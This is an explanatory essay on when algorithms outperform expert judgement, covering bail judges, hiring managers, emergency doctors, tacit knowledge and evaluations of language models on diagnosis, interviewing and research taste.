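Even a task that meets both conditions may suit an algorithm better. Kahneman and Klein expect algorithms to clearly outperform people where cues are very weak, because statistical analysis can detect faint regularities and a formula applies them consistently. They expect the same where cues are nearly perfect, as with driverless airport trains, because people's attention lapses. Intuition therefore has its best chance between these extremes, and in work where there are too few similar cases, or no clear enough outcome, to build a formula.

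### Why confidence is poor evidence of accuracy

Experts often defend a judgement by saying how sure they are of it. In the 1950s Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, using field tests and an interview. He felt strongly that he had got to know each candidate and could predict how they would do. Results from the training school showed that the assessments predicted almost nothing. Knowing this did not make him less confident about the next candidate, an experience he later called the illusion of validity.

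Kahneman and Klein explain that people's confidence in a judgement depends largely on how well the information fits together, and much less on how good it is. An interviewer may count an applicant's eloquence and ease as two separate strengths, though both come from the same comfortable upbringing. Weak, redundant evidence can therefore make people more confident than sound evidence that points to different conclusions.

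A wrong intuition feels the same as a right one. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people immediately think the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents. Checking takes seconds, but many people see no reason to do it. About half of the undergraduates asked at top American universities gave the wrong answer, as did about 90 per cent at somewhat less selective ones.

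Some professionals, such as weather forecasters and engineers, know the limits of their competence and typically refuse to judge matters outside it. They work in fields with standard methods, clear feedback and direct consequences for mistakes. Their confidence may be a useful sign of accuracy, but in these fields an employer could check the person's record instead.

### Broken-leg cases

In Meehl's example, Professor Glotz normally goes to the cinema on 90 per cent of Fridays, but he has broken his leg. A broken-leg case is one with a rare, decisive fact that a person can see and the formula does not include. Adding such facts to the formula is seldom practical, because there are so many possible ones and each appears too rarely in past cases for anyone to estimate its weight.

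According to Recht, Meehl ended his 1954 book by insisting that someone count how often such exceptions prove right. The count has to include false alarms. Suppose a formula that always predicts a cinema trip is right on 90 of 100 Fridays. A cautious clinician departs from it on eight Fridays, and Glotz stays at home on six of them. The clinician gains six correct predictions and loses two, for a total of 94. A more eager clinician departs from the formula on 20 Fridays and correctly predicts eight of the ten when Glotz stays at home. This clinician gains eight and loses 12, for a total of 86. Someone who counted only the successes would prefer the eager clinician, who does worse than the formula.

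The same reasoning applies to probability forecasts. In the earlier example of 100 parolees with identical records, 30 of whom would fail, the formula's Brier score was 0.21. The expert who gave half the men a 0.6 chance of failing and the rest a chance of 0, sorting them no better than at random, scored a worse 0.30. Now suppose the expert knows something outside the record, and the 50 men given a 0.6 chance include all 30 who fail. Each of those failures adds 0.4², or 0.16, and each of the 20 successes adds 0.6², or 0.36, for a total of 4.8 + 7.2 = 12. The other 50 men all succeed, as forecast, and add nothing. The expert's average is therefore 0.12, much better than the formula's 0.21, because the forecasts vary as much as before but now follow a real difference between the men.

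Between these extremes, an expert can have useful information and still score worse than the formula. If the suspect half contains 20 of the 30 failures, the expert scores 0.24, which is worse than the formula. Yet 40 per cent of the men in that half fail, compared with 20 per cent in the other. Someone who kept the expert's sorting but ignored the expert's numbers could forecast 0.4 for the suspect half and 0.2 for the other, and would score 0.20, better than both the expert and the formula. Anyone who compared only the accuracy of the expert and the formula would have dismissed this expert, although the sorting held information that the formula lacked.

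### A test for information outside the record

Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, devised a way to detect such information even when the expert predicts badly. Write X for the recorded facts, Y for the outcome and Ŷ for the expert's forecast. If the expert knows nothing useful beyond the record, then among people with the same X, Ŷ is unrelated to Y. The test looks for evidence against that claim in four steps:

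1. Pair up people whose recorded facts are identical, or as close as possible.
2. For each pair, toss a coin to decide whether to swap the expert's two forecasts.
3. Count the errors in the resulting dataset, and repeat the whole procedure many times.
4. See how often the swapped forecasts do as well as the real ones.

If an expert uses only the record, swapping their forecasts for two people with the same record should make no difference to accuracy on average. If such swaps nearly always add errors, the expert was probably using something else to tell the people apart. Researchers can run this test without knowing what that was or building a rival algorithm.

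The researchers tried the test on 3,617 patients who came to three American emergency departments with bleeding in the gut. Doctors had to decide whom to admit to hospital. A standard formula, the Glasgow-Blatchford score, rates the risk from nine facts, including pulse, blood pressure and haemoglobin. The researchers counted an admission as correct if the patient needed an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and had to return within 30 days. About 42 per cent of patients had one of these outcomes.

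The formula was slightly more accurate than the doctors. The doctors admitted 86 per cent of patients, including 99 per cent of those who had a bad outcome, and 55 per cent of their decisions were correct. Admitting everyone who scored above 1 would have meant admitting 80 per cent of patients, including 98 per cent of those who had a bad outcome, and 60 per cent of decisions would have been correct. Raising the cut-off to 7 would have made 79 per cent of decisions correct, but more than a quarter of the patients who had a bad outcome would have been sent home.

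Even so, the doctors passed the test. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical scores on all nine facts, swapping the decisions would have added errors in 42 pairs and removed errors in two. Swapping would have changed nothing in the other 956 pairs, because the doctors had treated both patients alike or both patients had the same outcome. None of the 1,000 datasets with randomly swapped decisions had fewer errors than the doctors' real decisions.

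Alur and colleagues conclude that greater accuracy alone does not justify replacing the doctors. The evidence supports a narrower claim than it may seem to, because some of what the doctors knew beyond the score's nine inputs could be added to the score. The researchers' example is whether the patient takes blood thinners, which a form could ask about, though hospital records sometimes lack this information. The test also detects extra information without measuring its value, and here that information made a visible difference in only 44 pairs.

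Admission may also have affected the outcomes. Patients in hospital are more likely to have a procedure than patients at home, so some admissions could have caused the outcome that made them count as correct. The researchers think this problem is greatly reduced because a specialist, not the emergency doctor, usually decided on procedures, but they list it as a limitation of the method.

### Managers and judges who overrule algorithms

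An override is a person's decision to depart from an algorithm's recommendation. If people override only when they have decisive information that the algorithm lacks, those who override more often should get better results.

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2017), in *Discretion in Hiring*, checked this at 15 firms that hired for simple service jobs, comparable to data entry or call-centre work. The firms began rating applicants green, yellow or red with an online test, but let managers hire whom they liked. Workers got weeks of paid training and typically stayed only 99 days, so the firms cared a great deal about how long people stayed. Relying on the test lengthened the average stay by about 15 per cent, according to *Testing versus Manager Discretion in Hiring*, a summary of the work from the American research organisation NBER.

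The researchers counted an exception whenever a manager hired an applicant rated yellow or red while someone with a better rating went unhired. Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner, even when their applicants had similar test scores. Some of the firms recorded output per hour, and the researchers found no evidence there that these managers were choosing people who would leave sooner but work harder.

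The data did not include job offers, however, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had turned the job down would appear to have made an exception. Hoffman and colleagues tried to limit this problem but could not observe it directly. They also compared managers with one another, so their results do not show whether particular exceptions were wise.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) found that a minority of bail judges made helpful exceptions to an algorithm's recommendations. The study covered 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city in the United States. The judges saw a risk score and a recommendation, and they overrode 12 per cent of recommendations to release and 54 per cent of recommendations to detain. By law they could consider only the risk that a defendant would miss court or be arrested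 for a new crime, so they could not justify poor results by citing other goals.

Lenient judges will see more misconduct simply because they release riskier people, so the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. They also had to estimate what jailed defendants would have done if released. They could extrapolate from the results of judges who released almost everyone, because the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random within each shift. Without this step, the data would have been consistent with anything from none to 98 per cent of judges doing worse than the algorithm.

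An estimated 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 per cent. About 69 per cent of judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random, though the margin of error on that figure is wide. The remaining 10 per cent beat the algorithm, but only about 5 per cent of all judges beat a more sophisticated one.

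To learn what set the better judges apart, Angelova and colleagues divided the 62 into two groups. They called judges low-skill if there was at least a 90 per cent probability that they did worse than the algorithm, and the rest high-skill. The high-skill group may therefore include some judges who did not beat the algorithm, although the group as a whole had 1.5 points less misconduct.

Both groups overrode the algorithm about equally often and gave similar weight to the facts it used. The researchers then trained a model to imitate each group's decisions from those facts, much as Goldberg had modelled his psychologists. The low-skill judges did worse than their model, as most of Goldberg's psychologists had, but the high-skill judges did better than theirs, so whatever else they considered improved their decisions.

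Low-skill judges were more likely to jail people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, though neither fact strongly predicted misconduct. They were also more likely to release people accused of violence against an adult, or people about whom court staff had noted a particular danger, even though those facts did predict misconduct. After a hearing about an unrelated defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, low-skill judges' release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while high-skill judges' rate barely changed. Among the 28 judges who answered a survey, the high-skill ones reported giving less weight to race and more to mental health, drug problems and money.

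The better judges had little opportunity to gain their lead by reading defendants well. Judges in this city generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which took place by video, usually lasted less than five minutes and rarely included any questions to the defendant. Much of what they knew was therefore in writing, and software might also have used it. Yet the extra details that the researchers managed to extract from the reports explained almost none of the better judges' lead.

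High-skill judges relied less on money bail and more often ordered supervision or treatment for drug and alcohol problems. Part of their lead may therefore come from these measures keeping people out of trouble, rather than from better prediction. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also caution that 62 judges is a small sample, and they treat the findings about what the better judges noticed as suggestive.

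Differences in skill do seem to last. Judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second, with a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for chance. But a court could not easily identify the better judges in advance. Years of experience, a law degree and a past as a prosecutor made no detectable difference. Only a background in police work did, and it was associated with worse results. Meehl's advice to score the exceptions is therefore sound but hard to apply to individuals. Even with about 600 cases per judge, the researchers found most individual estimates too imprecise to determine reliably how good a particular judge was.

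## Whether skill that experts cannot put into words can be automated

Angelova and colleagues found that some bail judges made better exceptions than others, but the written reports explained almost none of the difference. The better judges might not have been able to explain it either. Software can now learn from examples, so the fact that even the best practitioners cannot describe a skill is a much weaker argument against automating it than many people think. The argument was strong when programmers had to write out every rule.

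### Polanyi's thesis and Dreyfus's argument

Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-British chemist turned philosopher, wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". Most people can pick out a friend's face in a crowd but cannot say how. Polanyi noted that the police had partly solved this problem by asking witnesses to choose from pictures of noses, mouths and other features. But witnesses still have to match each picture to a memory, and they cannot say how they do that.

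Polanyi's other examples include riding a bicycle. A cyclist who starts to fall steers into the fall, and for a given lean, the sharpness of the curve has to vary inversely with the square of the speed. Hardly any cyclists know this rule, and learning it would not teach anyone to ride. He thought that even using a written rule takes some skill that the rule leaves out, so experts could not capture all of their skill by writing down more of what they know.

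A programmer needs a complete description of a task to automate it, but the people who do the task well often cannot supply one. The economist David Autor named this problem Polanyi's paradox.

From 1965, the American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus used a similar idea to argue against artificial intelligence. In *Mind over Machine* (1986), he and his brother Stuart described how people progress from novice to expert. A learner driver changes gear at the speed the instructor names, while an experienced driver goes by the sound and feel of the car. The brothers also tested a chess master, Julio Kaplan, who had to add up numbers read out about once a second while playing at five seconds a move. He still more than held his own against a slightly weaker master, which suggests that he was not consciously calculating his moves.

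Dreyfus's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Beginners follow rules, but experts recognise a situation and respond to it.
2. When someone asks experts for their rules, they give the ones they learned as beginners. A program made of those rules will not become expert.
3. Adding more rules does not help, because someone has to judge which ones apply, and rules for judging that would need further rules.
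4. Computers can only follow rules, so they cannot become experts.

The first three steps are a good criticism of the "expert systems" of the 1980s, which engineers built by interviewing specialists and turning their answers into if-then rules. The fourth step uses "rules" in a different sense. A computer always follows rules, but they can be rules of arithmetic that contain nothing about chess or driving. Similarly, Kaplan's brain cells presumably obey the laws of chemistry, but that doesn't mean he plays chess by following chemical rules.

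### What learning from examples changes

Suppose a nurse can tell which newborn babies are ill but cannot explain how. A camera rates each baby from 0 to 10 for paleness and for stillness. A program multiplies each rating by a weight, adds the results and sounds an alarm if the total is above 10. Both weights start at 1.

The first baby scores 8 for paleness and 3 for stillness, a total of 11, so the alarm sounds. The nurse says the baby is well. The program then lowers each weight by a hundredth of the matching rating, to 0.92 and 0.97, which brings the total down to 10.27. That is still too high, so the program repeats the correction. The weights become 0.84 and 0.94, the total is 9.54, and the alarm stops. The next baby scores 7 and 8, which gives 13.4. The alarm sounds, the nurse agrees, and the weights stay as they are. The program now classifies both babies correctly, although nobody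 specified how much paleness should count.

Modern systems may have billions of weights and a better method of correcting them, but the principle is the same. Training looks for the weights *w* that make this average as small as possible over *n* examples:

(1/n) × Σᵢ L(f_w(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is what the record contains about case *i*, f_w(xᵢ) is the program's answer, yᵢ is the answer that counts as right, and L is the penalty for the difference between the two. The expert's rule does not appear in the formula, so an expert's inability to state it does not by itself prevent automation.

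People still have to choose the program's inputs. If the nurse goes by how the baby's skin feels, the camera's ratings leave that out and no choice of weights can recover it. People must decide what counts as the right answer. A program trained on the nurse's opinions as yᵢ will learn the nurse's mistakes too, but one trained on later blood tests could become more accurate than the nurse. People must also decide how heavily to penalise a missed infection relative to a false alarm.

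Dreyfus later accepted that a network could learn without being given rules, but he doubted that it would draw the same lessons from examples as a person would. He told a story, possibly a legend, about a network that seemed to have learned to spot tanks in photographs but had actually learned to recognise the weather, because the pictures with tanks were taken on a different day from the others. The story shows why developers have to test a program on new cases where such coincidences don't hold.

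Language models first learn by predicting the next word in text that people wrote. Case reports and court opinions contain traces of skills that the doctors and judges who wrote them could not have explained, and a model can learn from these traces without anyone describing the skills. Only tests can show whether the model has learned enough of a skill to do the task.

### Diagnosing patients and interviewing applicants

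Polanyi described how a medical student at first sees almost nothing in a chest X-ray and slowly learns to see what the specialist sees. Diagnosis from written records depends less on the eye, and language models are already good at it. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024) compared models from OpenAI's o1 series with physicians. On written cases about managing a patient's care, the model's median score was above 80 per cent, compared with about 34 per cent for physicians who had taken the same test with ordinary reference materials.

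The researchers also gave the model and two experienced physicians the same text from the records of just under 80 patients at a Boston emergency department and asked each for diagnoses. Other physicians graded the answers without knowing who had written them. At triage, when the records contained the least information, the model gave the exact diagnosis or a very close one in about two thirds of cases, compared with about half for each physician. By hospital admission, the model's accuracy was about 80 per cent, and the better physician's was only a few percentage points lower.

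These physicians could not examine or question the patients. Someone else had done that and chosen what to write down. The comparison therefore supports the model on combining facts, much as Meehl's comparisons supported formulas, but it provides little evidence about a physician at the bedside who notices that a patient winces. It also doesn't show whether the patients would have fared better. Whether a physician does better with the model's help is a separate question.

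Software has now gathered the facts in job interviews as well. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, worked with a recruitment company that was filling entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. They randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. The agent said at the start that it was an AI. In all three groups, applicants then took a standardised test, and a human recruiter reviewed the interview and the test and decided whether to offer a job.

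The company's recruiters expected the AI to do worse, but 9.73 per cent of applicants in the AI group received an offer, compared with 8.70 per cent in the human group, an increase of 12 per cent. Applicants in the AI group were also 17 per cent more likely to be hired and stay at least a month, mostly because more of them received offers. Among applicants who accepted an offer, those from the AI group were 6 per cent more likely to be in the job after a month, whereas we would have expected them to be more likely to leave if recruiters had just become less choosy. Jabarian and Henkel also report in a 2026 revision that the workers hired from the AI group were no less productive.

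Transcripts suggest this is because the AI covered more of the required topics and its interviews varied less. When a recruiter skips a question in one interview and asks it in the next, the two applicants are harder to compare, which adds noise while facts are being collected. But 5 per cent of applicants ended the interview because they did not want to talk to an AI, 7 per cent of the interviews had technical problems, and applicants found the conversation less natural.

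The experiment is weaker evidence about tacit skill than it first appears, because the company had put much of the job into words before the experiment began. Recruiters already worked from a guide that listed the questions and topics, and the AI used the same guide. The AI still had to choose follow-up questions and respond to what applicants said, which it did well enough for these jobs, but it did not decide whom to hire. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of recruitment software, adds that results from one provider, one labour market and one kind of job may not carry over to others. Jabarian also took an unpaid advisory post with the company after the study ended.

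*A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) describes employers' use of AI to assess recorded interview answers as also now widespread. AI's success in asking interview questions is not evidence that it scores the answers well.

### Work without an agreed right answer

Researchers could check diagnoses against the disease and hiring decisions against a month's employment, but a legal appeal has no comparable outcome to check against. In the war crimes appeal, GPT-4o followed precedent, whereas the federal judges tended to favour a sympathetic defendant. Posner and Saran then tried several changes to their instructions to make the model act more like a human judge, but none worked.

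Writing instructions for a model means trying to put what judges know into words, which Polanyi would have expected to be difficult. A developer could instead train a model on judges' past rulings, but would first have to decide whether the judges' leaning towards a sympathetic defendant was wisdom to copy or a bias to remove. This is the choice of yᵢ in the formula for learning, and more rulings would not settle it. Posner and Saran (2025), in *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, conclude that AI should support human judges rather than try to replicate them. Pruss and Allen, in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, criticise the separate hope that judges can become more objective by using language models as evidence of what a law's words mean.

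The result may also be out of date, because a current model might not treat the war crimes appeal as GPT-4o did. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) repeated 50 well-known findings about language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. By the end of that period, 44 per cent of the effects had largely disappeared and another 34 per cent had weakened considerably. For example, more than half of ChatGPT's references in a 2023 test were fake, but recent models rarely invent any. Among findings about models as judges, reviewers and raters, three in ten persisted or grew stronger, which is only slightly more than among the findings overall.

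Much newer models have done poorly at telling promising research ideas from poor ones, another skill that people attribute to experience. Baig, Joren and Benton tested this in *TASTE* with proposals for AI safety research. A Claude model wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal, first alone and then after discussing their disagreements in pairs.

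At first, when one researcher preferred one proposal to another, researchers from the other pair had the same preference 53 per cent of the time, about what chance would give. Baig and colleagues therefore kept only comparisons in which a researcher was strongly confident after the discussion and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. They estimate that other researchers would agree with the chosen answer 77 per cent of the time on the 92 comparisons that remained. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the chosen answer 60 per cent of the time, and the others did no better than chance. Guessing on so few comparisons would usually give a score between about 40 and 60 per cent.

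Some of the models' errors had little to do with taste. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated preference by as much as 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although their instructions, like the researchers', warned against this. Removing the question raised their accuracy by 17 points, but only 18 pairs were suitable for that check. Baig and colleagues also showed the models examples of the researchers' preferences, which helped some models but not others. The models often inferred crude patterns from them, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked. A few examples in a prompt teach a model much less than training on thousands, so this does not show that models cannot learn the skill.

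It is also unclear how much skill the test measures. The researchers had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals, six minutes each, and one reader of *TASTE* doubted that the researchers or the models had the resources to form a considered opinion. Nobody carried out the proposals to see which ones worked. A model with better judgement than the researchers would lose marks wherever it disagreed with them. Research also tends to give slow and ambiguous feedback, so it is a poor setting for developing reliable intuition.

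Models do much better when researchers can score the result. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models eight fixed problems in AI research and let them design experiments, while a separate program wrote the code. The study measured how much computing a model needed to match the best attempt by a human expert. Experts needed 2.3 times as much as Claude Opus 5.5, though the margin of error runs from 1.15 to 4.37. Each of the model's attempts also cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's.

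Choosing experiments in TasteVal, like the task in TASTE, takes judgement that researchers find hard to spell out. The difference is that the problem in TasteVal came with a score, while the only standard in TASTE was other people's opinion. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found a similar division in political science, where the newest models designed better studies than a leading scholar had published but mostly failed to choose better questions.

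A defender of the models could reply that the models are choosing good questions that people have overlooked. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) offers some support for this. The researchers asked models to choose a next step for a research project and compared the answers with the directions the project's human authors had proposed, without assuming that the authors were right. Many disagreements persisted when the researchers changed the prompts, and different models shared some preferences, so the models were not simply guessing.

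But consistent preferences can still be bad ones. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 research proposals, written by six models that had read the literature up to 2025, with papers that people published in 2026. The models chose the same broad topics and methods as people did but rarely arrived at the same concrete plans. Experts who did not know which proposals came from AI rated them below the human papers, and the gap was widest on chance of success. The AI proposals that resembled no human paper did worst, which suggests that the models were not finding overlooked opportunities. These ratings are still forecasts, and the only way to check them is to do the research.

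### Getting easy cases right every time

A model that does well on average may still fail unpredictably. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) tests this with 544 questions that people find easy, in 136 groups of four slightly different versions of much the same question. The five best of the 18 models answered 96 to 98 per cent of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right on every repeated try and every variant, they averaged 86 per cent.

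Even a model with no special weakness can fail in this way, because small error rates add up. If a model is right 97 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, it will answer all four versions of a question correctly about 89 per cent of the time (0.97⁴). The exam also overstates how often models fail at ordinary easy tasks, because the researchers built it from questions that some model had already got wrong.

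Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the models' wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with images than with text. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could more easily match adults on intelligence tests than match a one-year-old at perception. The results also fit the view of Polanyi, whose main example was recognising a face, that describing and reasoning in words cannot fully replace seeing. But the best models got most of the visual questions right, and more training could reduce the remaining errors, so the results do not show that software will never see well enough.

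Testing AI models on office work also reveals weaknesses that exams can miss. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI, the research organisation where Hong works. None met the standard Epoch AI would expect of an employee, though two had the highest scores on its index of AI capabilities.

People are not perfectly consistent either, as Goldberg found with his clinical psychologists. An institution can at least check a model's consistency easily, by giving it the same case several times with small changes in wording, and can send the case to a person if the answers differ. This would catch erratic mistakes but not those the model makes every time, such as judging a photograph by the weather. Finding those requires cases for which someone already knows the right answer.

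## Judges and doctors tested against algorithms on real cases

Courts and hospitals keep records of huge numbers of past decisions, but it is hard to use them to compare staff with an algorithm because the staff's decisions also determined which outcomes anyone could see. In New York, economists estimated that an algorithm could greatly reduce jailing without increasing missed court dates. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a randomised trial suggested that decisions based on a risk score alone would have been worse than the judge's. The two findings are compatible because the studies tested different algorithms in different courts and counted mistakes differently.

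### Missing outcomes and other aims

Suppose a judge releases 70 of 100 defendants and jails 30. An algorithm would also release 70, but it would jail ten of the people the judge released and release ten of those the judge jailed. Court records show how the first ten behaved after release, but not how the second ten would have behaved, so researchers can't simply count the algorithm's errors. This is the selective labels problem again. It also arises outside bail, since a bank never learns whether the people it turned down for loans would have repaid them.

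To estimate what jailed defendants would have done if released, researchers can assume they would have behaved like released defendants with the same record. But a judge may have jailed someone for a reason that isn't in the record, such as a threat made in the courtroom. The jailed defendants would then be riskier than released defendants with the same record, and the assumption would make the algorithm look better than it is.

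Recht pointed out that judges may also have aims beyond the outcome researchers measure. If a judge releases a mother for her children's sake and she misses court, a study that measures only missed court dates will count her release as a mistake, even if the judge correctly predicted that she would miss court.

### A simulated replacement for New York's judges

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) used more than 500,000 bail cases from New York City. State law required judges there to consider only whether a defendant would return to court, which narrowed their legitimate aims. The researchers trained an algorithm on released defendants' ages, charges and criminal records. The algorithm builds many decision trees in sequence, each designed to correct the errors of the trees before it (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi).

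The judges' release rate fell as risk rose, but it was nearly flat among the riskiest defendants. Judges released almost half of the 1 per cent whom the algorithm rated most likely to miss court. More than half of those released did miss it, even if the judges had seen something reassuring in them.

To deal with the missing outcomes, the researchers relied, as Angelova and colleagues later did, on courts assigning cases to judges more or less at random. For example, a lenient judge might release 90 of 100 defendants, of whom 15 miss court, while a stricter judge releases 80 of 100, of whom 13 miss court. The stricter judge has prevented two missed court dates by jailing ten more people. The algorithm starts with the lenient judge's 90 and jails the ten it considers riskiest. Because the lenient judge released those ten, their outcomes are on record. If six of them missed court, the algorithm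 would have prevented six missed dates by jailing the same number of extra people.

The real comparison had the same pattern. Many of the extra defendants whom stricter judges jailed were low-risk or medium-risk, when the judges could have jailed those ranked riskiest instead. But this method can only test an algorithm that jails more people than the lenient judges did, because it provides no outcomes for the people whom even those judges jailed.

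The study's best-known figures come from a simulation in which the algorithm decides every case. If it released the same share of defendants as the judges, failures to appear in court, which these figures count as "crime", would fall by up to 24.7 per cent. If it kept failures to appear at the same level, the number of people in jail would fall by up to 41.9 per cent. Other offences, including violent ones, also fell in the simulation.

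The researchers had to assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones with similar records. The comparison between strict and lenient judges supports that assumption but cannot prove it for every defendant. They also assumed that courts would follow the algorithm in every case and that defendants would behave as they did under human judges. The simulation therefore estimates what full automation could achieve rather than what would happen if judges only received the algorithm's advice.

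The gains did not depend on jailing more black and Hispanic defendants. When the researchers required the algorithm to release the same share of each racial group, missed court dates still fell by about 23 per cent. Equal release rates are only one of several definitions of fairness, but meeting this one would have reduced accuracy only slightly.

Kleinberg and colleagues also built a model that imitated the judges' own decisions, much as Goldberg had done with psychologists, and it too did better than the judges. Whatever the judges considered beyond the recorded facts, such as their impression of a defendant's manner, seems to have added more noise than useful information.

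Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, used New York data to test whether the judges simply had aims that the researchers overlooked. If a judge predicts accurately and jails everyone above some acceptable level of risk, the people released from one group should not miss court more often than the people jailed from another group would have if released. Nobody knows exactly how often the jailed group would have missed court, but results from more lenient judges set an upper limit. If the released group's rate is above that limit, no single level of acceptable risk can explain both decisions.

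The test allows a judge to set different levels for some kinds of defendant, for example according to the charge, provided the researcher specifies them in advance. Rambachan estimates that at least 20 per cent of New York judges make systematic prediction mistakes. The true share may be higher, because the test detects only mistakes that no permitted aim could explain, but the test does not show that the other judges are wrong. Rambachan also found that using an algorithm in the cases where such mistakes occur would improve on the existing system. This supports automating some bail decisions but does not establish that all of them should be automated.

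### Testing for heart attacks

Emergency doctors face a similar choice when they decide which patients to test for a heart attack. In *Diagnosing Physician Error*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2022) trained an algorithm to predict which patients would test positive, and looked for doctors' decisions that did not match the predicted risk. Selective labels are a problem here too, because untested patients have no test results, but hospital records show whether those patients later had heart problems or died.

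Doctors tested many patients whom the algorithm rated as low-risk, and those patients gained nothing from it. They also failed to test many high-risk patients, some of whom went on to have serious heart problems or die. Money and fear of lawsuits might explain the excess testing, but they do not easily explain why the same doctors order too few tests for the patients who need them most.

A doctor might have had good reasons to leave a high-risk patient untested, so the researchers also compared shifts. Doctors test more patients on some shifts than on others, and patients do not choose which shift they arrive on. The comparison supported the conclusion that high-risk patients benefit from more testing and low-risk patients do not.

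The doctors seemed to think about risk too simply and to give too much weight to typical symptoms such as chest pain. This fits the earlier evidence that experts combine facts badly, and is consistent with the finding that emergency doctors know things a standard formula leaves out.

### A randomised trial in Dane County

Researchers at Harvard's Access to Justice Lab and their colleagues avoided some of these difficulties by running an experiment with the courts of Dane County from mid-2017 to the end of 2019 (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System*). At a first hearing there, a court commissioner, who acts as the judge, chooses mainly between a signature bond, which lets people leave jail on a promise to return, and cash bail, which requires them to deposit money first.

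Court staff calculated the Public Safety Assessment, the nine-factor score introduced earlier, for every case. The county used its own rules to turn the result into a recommendation for a signature bond or cash bail. The commissioner received a printout with the scores and the recommendation only if the case number was even. A clerk assigned the numbers in sequence, so prosecutors could not influence which cases got a printout.

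The commissioner had more information than the score used. Hearings lasted only three to seven minutes, but a prosecutor and a defence lawyer were present. The commissioner read a police officer's sworn account of the incident, and the defence lawyer often described the defendant's home, job and family. These hearings gave the decision-maker a better chance to use facts from outside the record than Harris County's did.

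Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 first arrests, about 40 per cent of the cases in the trial. The table uses counts from an earlier version of the article (2024).

| | Printout withheld | Printout shown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of cases | 943 | 948 |
| Recommendation was cash bail | 36.5% | 35.3% |
| Judge required cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |
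| Judge was more lenient than the recommendation | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Judge was harsher than the recommendation | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| All departures from the recommendation | 30.1% | 24.5% |

Seeing the recommendation made the judge somewhat more likely to agree with it. To find out whether the decisions also got better, the researchers had to count two kinds of error. One is a signature bond for someone who is then arrested again, which the records show. The other, which they cannot show, is needless bail, meaning cash bail for someone who would not have been arrested again on a signature bond.

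Random assignment solves the problem. It makes the share of people who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond about the same in both groups. Each of these people gets either a signature bond, which is visible, or needless bail, which is not. If the printout raises the visible share by one percentage point, it must lower the hidden share by one point:

change in needless bail = −(change in signature bonds with no new arrest)

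*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) gives counts from the first analysis of the trial. Without the printout, 211 of 943 people (22.4 per cent) got a signature bond and had a new arrest, compared with 202 of 948 (21.3 per cent) with it. The share who got a signature bond and had no new arrest rose from 52.4 to 53.1 per cent, so needless bail fell by about 0.7 points. Together, the two kinds of error fell by about 1.7 percentage points.

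Chance could easily produce a difference that small, since a simple calculation from these counts gives a margin of error of about seven points either way. Ben-Michael and colleagues, using slightly updated data and a more refined method, also found no significant change in the error rate. These results do not rule out a modest benefit or harm.

Results from the full trial were similar. In *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024) report that 28 per cent of cases with the printout led to a new arrest or citation, compared with 27 per cent without it. Missed court dates and days in jail did not differ significantly either. The printout did change decisions. Among people with the second-highest score for new crime, 45 per cent got a signature bond with the printout, compared with 58 per cent without it.

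Several officials could hold the hearings in the trial, but Commissioner Jason Hanson held the overwhelming majority. The trial therefore cannot show whether Dane County's judges are generally good or whether Hanson is one of the few who beat an algorithm, like the minority that Angelova and colleagues found. Hanson also told the researchers that he had become better at guessing the scores on the printouts he did not get. If so, the two groups of cases differed less than the researchers intended, which would make any effect of the printout harder to detect. He was sure that the printout improved his decisions and said he would be "astonished" to learn that it had no effect on outcomes.

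Hanson's aims also differed somewhat from the published measure. Under Wisconsin law, bail should be only as high as needed to make the person return to court, and in practice the choice between a signature bond and cash bail depended mainly on the risk that the person would not return. The main published results count new arrests instead, so some apparent misjudgements may come from a judge following the law.

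### The score and a language model on their own

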